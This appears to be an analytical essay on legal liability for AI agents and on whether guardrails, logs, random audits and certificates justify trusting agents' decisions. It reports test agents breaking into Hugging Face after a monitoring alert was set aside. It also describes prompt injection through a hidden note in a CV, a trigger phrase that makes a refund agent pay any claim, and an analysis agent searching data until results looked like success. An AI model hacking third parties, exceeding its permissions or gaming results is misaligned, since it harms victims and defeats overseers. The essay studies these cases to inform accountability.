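Some lawyers think existing rules are mostly good enough. Herbosch (2025) concludes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI fits traditional liability better than people generally assume. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. According to Stanciuc, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks also prefer existing liability law to new regulation.

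The calculation supports this view when victims can get the evidence and defendants can pay. Both conditions hold when a large retailer's agent leaks an address. But a person harmed by an agent that a stranger runs at home may not even find out whom to sue.

A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes making whoever runs a model responsible for everything it does, including under criminal law where a company would answer for an employee's crime. The rule is simple, and a company couldn't avoid it by using an open model. But it would have the least effect on operators with the least to lose, and it could punish people for behaviour that only the developer could have discovered.

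Others want developers to bear more of the cost. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. The Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability for developers of the most powerful systems when those systems cause catastrophic harm, because victims can't prove negligence if the developer keeps the evidence private. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

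The case for developer liability is strong when the cause lies in the model's training, which the operator can neither see nor change, but weak when it lies in the operator's own choices. The refund agent's operator, not the model's developer, set a $200 limit on single refunds and forgot to limit the daily total. Liability can deter users who know about a danger. A Lawfare article gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate, and argues that it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable.

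Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer that must pay for every shop's mistakes might prefer to run refunds itself, with its own limits, and leave shops to choose between that service and none.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable, though only for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI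 Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The user in the Australian fitness case would probably escape liability, since he seems not to have expected any hacking, but the developer would have to defend its safeguards. This division seems sensible, because a user can rarely predict such behaviour and a developer can test for it.

A developer that tests for dangers also creates evidence that future claimants could use against it. This may be part of why Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan argues that government bodies or neutral experts should check in advance that developers are investigating those risks properly. Lawmakers could also reduce the problem by putting developers that fail to look for dangers in a worse legal position than those that do look. The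 "should have known" part of the Hawley and Murphy test partly does this.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI developed the models, ran the platform and operated the agents, so it was the only company to hold responsible. It still isn't clear that any law required OpenAI to pay.

Forlini (2026) gives most of the sequence of events in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the June warning, and *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports the September notices.

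| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by test agents, and staff decide the test can continue |
| 8–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, mostly from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
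| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives an internal alert, then finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its own, along with an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research |
| Late September | OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties affected by this and other incidents |

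Hugging Face, the victim, detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI had much better access to the agents' activity but didn't know for about a week that they had breached Hugging Face. It promptly disclosed its role, the day after finding the evidence.

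*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that OpenAI had no legal obligation to disclose the incident. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report critical incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure. In October, according to Stanciuc, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, but its warning is not a law.

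Hugging Face had to handle the immediate recovery. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety guardrails blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with an open model on its own computers.

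Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, which partly met the first request, but Forlini notes that its August report left out the prompt its researchers had used. The $100 million was meant to benefit the public and shouldn't be read as an estimate of Hugging Face's losses.

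If Hugging Face had sued, negligence would probably have been its best claim. The June alert suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble, and an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month earlier. Booth quotes an OpenAI employee as saying the system used for evaluations wasn't monitored by default. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", but it did not admit carelessness. It could reply that staff had assessed the alert and that nobody had seen an attack like this before. Many American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and much of Hugging Face's loss was staff time and consultants' fees.

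Hugging Face's other legal options look weaker. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so there may be a contract claim, but only if the site's terms cover what a customer's test agents do. Vicarious liability would require a court to treat the agents like employees. The new EU directive wouldn't help even if the attack had happened after December, because Hugging Face is a company and the attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. American hacking law requires intent, and OpenAI says the agents' behaviour was unintended. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence in a Californian court, but Hugging Face would still have to prove its case.

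State attorneys general have more ways to get the facts than most victims do. By mid-August more than a dozen had asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month. Under the Hawley and Murphy bill, prosecutors could ask whether OpenAI knew or should have known that its agents could hack, and whether its safeguards were reasonable. The first point would be easy to establish, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time.

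## Do these measures justify trusting an agent's decisions?

These measures mostly justify trusting an operator to limit and remedy an agent's mistakes, and they are not evidence that the agent decides correctly. A shop with a daily refund limit, a reliable log and enough money to pay claims can reasonably trust that its agent's mistakes will stay small, that staff can trace them and that customers can get compensation. The best evidence of correct decisions comes from checking a random sample of them, and it goes out of date when the model, the tools or the customers change.

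### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to everyone else, whereas public debate often treats more trust as the goal. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. Polls measure people's attitudes, which reveal little about whether the person or thing they trust is trustworthy. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mocks the argument that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. OpenClaw's reported 4.5 million installations a week are no better as evidence that it is safe.

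Many philosophers also separate trust from reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that trust requires a commitment. If a friend often happens to bring enough lunch for two, you may come to rely on it, but you can feel betrayed only if the friend has given you reason to count on it. On this view, the owner of the cracked kettle relies on the refund agent but trusts the shop, because only the shop has made her a promise.

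Computer scientists use "trust" more loosely, but they too need to know what someone expects of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI system as a belief that the system will keep to a particular contract, held by someone who stands to lose if it doesn't. A contract can be any definite expectation. The shop might expect its agent never to pay one customer more than $200 a day, or to refund everyone the law entitles to a refund. The shop could have excellent reasons to trust the agent to stay within the daily limit, but poor reasons to trust it to give every refund the law requires.

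Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, one could secretly make the system worse and see whether people trust it less. Someone who trusts an agent because of its polished interface would trust it just as much after the change, so that trust is unwarranted even if the agent is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

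### Good judgement or good containment?

An agent can have a clean record because it decides well or because something else stops its bad decisions. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work at Wajo, which makes a personal assistant called Fo, and they tested Fo in a simulated world of businesses and people. Sixty of the tasks contained a trap. In one, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft but hasn't agreed to send it, so the agent should ask first.

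| Version | Trap runs without a violation | Clear harms | Errands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary models with basic instructions | 59–75% | 15–34 in about 170 runs each | 50–64% |
| Fo without guardrails | 88% | 5 in 173 runs | 70% |
| Fo with guardrails | 94% | 0 in 172 runs | 71% |

With the guardrails on, Fo still decided to send much the same unrequested emails, but a guardrail held each one until the user had answered. Fo also wrote private details, such as a relative's diagnosis, into messages to other people, and a guardrail usually removed them before delivery. The guardrails therefore improved outcomes but not Fo's judgement. Fo's instructions, tools and background information seemed to improve its judgement, but unevenly from run to run. Where no guardrail applied, as when someone proposed a meeting, Fo committed its user to it as readily as the version without guardrails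 did.

A user who saw no unwanted emails for a month would therefore be right to trust Fo not to send any, but wrong to conclude that Fo would ask when it should. The mistake would matter as soon as the user gave Fo a new power that no guardrail covered.

Wajo tested its own product, and its staff decided which violations were clear harms. They also reported that when the privacy guardrail changed a message, it usually removed something the user had wanted to share, such as travel dates. OpenClaw, tested as installed, avoided violations in 74% of trap runs, though it had fewer tools than Fo.

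### What each measure is evidence of

| Measure | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Daily refund limit outside the model | No customer receives more than $200 a day from the agent | Whether any refund or refusal was right |
| Activity log | The agent took these actions | Whether they were right, and whether anyone looked |
| Approval by a person | The software asked someone | Whether that person understood the request |
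| Certificate | The shop passed certain checks on a certain date | Whether it would pass other checks, or the same ones today |
| Liability rule | Someone has a reason to be careful | Whether they were careful, and whether they can pay |
| Random checks of decisions | How often the agent was wrong in that period | How often it will be wrong after a change |

Even the evidence about losses can be weaker than it seems. A limit of $200 per customer still allows up to $20,000 in undeserved refunds if 100 customers write in on one day. A limit on the shop's total daily refunds would contain the loss much better. Neither limit protects the kettle's owner from being wrongly refused, because an agent can refuse every request and stay within both limits.

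For a rule this simple, the shop could go further and prove that the policy engine never lets a customer's total pass $200. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, explain that testing tries a finite number of cases, while formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observes that people don't need trust where they have proof, and that they need it because all guarantees are incomplete. With a proof, the shop would no longer need to trust the limit, provided that every payment went through the engine. It would still need to trust the agent's judgement about whether the kettle arrived cracked, since nobody can reduce that question to a formula about the customer's message.

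Certificates can also raise expectations about things they don't cover. Tausch and colleagues cite research from 1999 on a seal that certified online shops' business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. A certificate for an agent's access controls could similarly lead customers to expect fair decisions.

O'Neill asks whether any system of accountability gives people a reason to behave better and whether it gives outsiders evidence they can use. Strict liability might make the shop very careful, but a customer could still have no idea how often the agent is wrong.

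### What 3,000 checks can establish

Suppose the shop's agent has made 50,000 refund decisions, about 16 months of work at 100 a day. Staff pick 3,000 at random, check them and find no breach of the shop's rules or the law. If the agent's true breach rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is:

```
(1 − p)^3,000

which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000
```

If the agent's breach rate were higher than 1 in 1,000, a sample with no breaches would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians call 1 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound. The actual rate may be much lower, or even zero. But the sample can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, at which the agent would have made about 50 breaches in 50,000 decisions.

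| Breaches found in 3,000 checks | 95% upper bound | Breaches this allows in 50,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 79 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 105 |
| 3 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 129 |

At four minutes each, 3,000 checks take 200 hours. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean checks, or 2,000 hours, which is a lot of work for a shop.

The calculation is easy, but it depends on several assumptions:

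- **The sample is random and includes refusals.** If staff check only refunds that the agent paid, they will never see the customer it wrongly turned away.
- **Staff recognise every breach.** If they miss half, the bound doubles, and the clean sample allows 100 breaches. A manager who rewards clean results gives staff a reason to miss some.
- **Staff apply the right standard.** If the handbook wrongly sets a 14-day limit for faulty goods, they will pass every unlawful refusal that follows it.
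- **Later decisions resemble the sample.** The bound applies to the 50,000 decisions from which staff drew the sample. Using it to predict next year's breaches assumes that nothing important changes.

Jacovi and colleagues set out much the same conditions for what they call extrinsic trust, which is based on a system's record instead of its reasoning. They describe this kind of trust as trust in the evaluation scheme.

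Breaches that come in clusters don't spoil a random sample of past decisions, but they make next year's rate harder to predict.

A new model most obviously breaks the last assumption. In the stress test by Li, Fung and colleagues, the violation rate of OpenAI's model more than tripled from one version to the next. If the shop's supplier replaces the model, the 3,000 checks are evidence only about the old agent. The shop could run the same 3,000 requests through the new model, since it already knows the right answers, though real customers might have replied differently to a different agent. New tools are harder to test this way. If the agent begins to arrange instalment loans, none of the old requests will show how well it does so.

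Hostile customers cause a different problem, because they choose their requests. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent pay any claim, and the phrase appears by chance in one ordinary request in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 97% chance of missing it. A customer who discovers the phrase can use it every time and post it online, after which the breach rate depends on how many people read the post.

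The refund limit is most useful here because it holds no matter how often customers try the trick. The two measures work well together against ordinary mistakes. If each of the 50 possible breaches is an undeserved refund of at most $200, the shop loses at most $10,000 over 16 months.

Wajo found no clear harms in 172 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 1.7% on the rate of clear harm. But it ran each of the 60 trap tasks three times, and repeated runs of one task may well end the same way. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the bound to about 5%.

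An agent's stated confidence can't replace these checks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that stated confidence may mislead users, and suggests testing whether people judge an agent more accurately when they see its measured reliability instead.

### Do safeguards change how much people trust AI?

These measures sometimes justify trusting an agent's decisions, though the change in trust has little to do with how reliable the AI is. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. A quarter had a human adviser. The rest had an AI adviser that came with no quality information, a certificate from a well-known German testing agency, or a formal proof that it took account of their preferences. Average trust in the three AI versions was almost the same, at 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5. On average, people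 gave about €56,000 to the AI with the proof and €52,000 to the AI with no quality information, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

It may have been reasonable to ignore the certificate, because its description included a warning that it did not ensure correct functioning. The proof should have counted for more. It made people feel that they understood the adviser better, although it contained very little information about how the adviser worked. The participants' trust changed substantially after they learned that their investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. A single result, which depended partly on the market, therefore influenced their trust more than a mathematical guarantee did.

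Warnings can even increase people's trust in a compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's choice of job candidate. Only 2.7% of those who saw a simple disclaimer correctly identified the problem, compared with 17.2% of those interrupted by an alert. But people who saw alerts or constant reminders and still missed the attack often came away trusting the agent more. They took the warning as a sign of a well-made product, and one said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". Alerts helped most when the problem was easy to check, as with a cover letter, and much less with a long travel itinerary.

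Other studies of AI tools that only produce text show how loosely trust, reliability and behaviour are connected:

- In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly lowered their trust in it but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them.
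- *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that AI-written information scored 3.92 out of 5 for trust when its label named a human source, and 3.78 when the label named an AI.
- *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) studied an assistant for literature reviews that makes its users stop and check its work. Even so, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in summaries that nobody had checked.

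Explanations have a similar weakness. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people trust AI systems more. More trust is good if the system is right, but an agent can also fluently explain a wrong refusal.

The most encouraging result comes from *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks. Their trust in the agent varied by task. It was lowest (3.10 out of 5) when the agent emailed a professor, and they strongly wanted it to ask before sending (4.65). They worried less when it checked which assignment to hand in, where the stakes were higher but they could verify the answer. Some regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they thought the result was good. Twenty students are too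 few to generalise from, but their caution was sensible, since a sent email can't be taken back. However, they were cautious about the consequences of a mistake, which doesn't show that they could tell how likely a mistake was.

None of these studies ran the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, in which researchers change an agent's actual reliability and see whether people's trust changes too. The shop could try this in a test environment with its own staff, giving half of them a version of the agent that makes more mistakes and counting how often each group checks a decision. If both groups checked equally often, their trust would have little to do with the agent's performance.

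### Models of trust in regulation

Most users can't test an agent themselves, so they have to depend on someone else to do it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to study when that works. In this kind of model, players tend to copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay the extra cost of making it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay to enforce the rules.

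What a regulator gains by enforcing, compared with doing nothing, depends on how it earns its income:

```
basic model:         −c − x(1 − y)v
reward for catches:  −c + x(1 − y)(r − v)
conditional trust:   −c + xb + x(1 − y)(r − v)
```

Here *c* is the cost of enforcement, *x* the share of users who adopt, *y* the share of developers who are safe, *v* the cost of punishing a developer, *r* the reward for catching one, and *b* the funding that a regulator receives when users adopt.

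In the basic model, enforcement always leaves regulators worse off, so they stop enforcing and developers stop paying for safety. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers makes enforcement worthwhile while there are some to catch. Once every developer is safe, regulators earn no rewards and relax enforcement, and unsafe developers return, so safety can rise and fall in cycles.

Under conditional trust, users adopt AI only if the regulator is known to do its job, so a regulator that doesn't enforce the rules loses its funding. If enforcement costs 0.5 (*c*) and secures funding worth 4 (*b*), the regulator gains 3.5 by enforcing, even when every user adopts and every developer is safe. If enforcement costs 5 instead, the regulator loses 1 and stops enforcing. Users who trust conditionally can therefore keep a regulator doing its job, but only if enforcement costs less than the funding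 it secures.

The model assumes that users know each regulator's reputation and that regulators earn more when more people use AI. The second assumption may fit a private certifier, but it poorly describes a public body such as the CMA. The model also doesn't let users choose between rival products. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) replaced the simple players with language models and found that conditional trust could make matters worse, though results varied between language models. Language models aren't a reliable stand-in for the public, but these differing results suggest that the benefit of critical users depends on how the players make decisions.

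Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, treat trust as checking less often, which is closer to what an operator does. One of their strategies is to check every time until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, and then only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this averages 4.75 checks instead of ten. The model has three stable outcomes: nobody adopts unsafe AI, everyone adopts unsafe AI, or everyone adopts safe AI. The good outcome, where everyone adopts safe AI, is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety.

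The cost of checking also affects whether developers are safe. In one set of simulations, where the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, developers still became safe when checking cost little. When a check cost an eighth of the benefit of using safe AI, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost a quarter of that benefit, users eventually gave up on AI and most developers stopped being safe.

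Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call models of this kind highly stylised and say that researchers still need to connect them with experiments. Han helped to write both game models, so this warning comes from within the field. The numbers aren't predictions about any real market. Even without them, it's plausible that easy checking matters, because people who can't easily check have to trust everyone or no one.

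### Do visible safeguards breed false confidence?

Critics of visible safeguards fear that people relax when they see one and stop noticing what it misses. Some people missed an attack and then trusted the agent more, which is good evidence for this. Yan's experiment is weaker evidence. The participants who wrote their own permission rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, and they approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Having rules may have made them relax, but the groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

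The usual reply is that trusting an agent without safeguards is even less justified. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a report by people who built an agent to analyse product experiments, attributes the agent's trustworthiness to the constraints around the model, such as validated tools and a fixed format for reports. The agent was less reliable where those constraints didn't apply. Its tendency to be helpful could even lead it to search the data until something looked like a success, unless people had set the criteria for launching a product in advance.

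Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how many mistakes the guardrail stops. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and attentive staff catch half of them. After the shop adds a guardrail, the staff relax and catch only a tenth of the mistakes it lets through.

| Situation | Guardrail stops | Staff stop | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail, attentive staff | 0 | 50 | 50 |
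| Guardrail stops 80%, relaxed staff | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Guardrail stops 30%, relaxed staff | 30 | 7 | 63 |
| Guardrail doesn't cover this kind of mistake, relaxed staff | 0 | 10 | 90 |

With these numbers, the guardrail makes up for careless staff if it stops more than about 44% of mistakes. If it stops fewer than that, the shop is worse off than before. The last row is the most worrying for the refund agent, because a spending limit stops most large overpayments but no wrongful refusals. If the limit makes staff relax about everything, more customers like the kettle's owner will lose money they are owed.

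The critics' argument is therefore strongest against vague reassurance, such as a badge that calls the agent safe, and much weaker against a safeguard whose limits people know. The shop could tell its staff and customers that a separate program stops the agent from paying anyone more than $200 a day but doesn't check refusals. It could also tell them how many wrong decisions staff found in the last 3,000 they checked.
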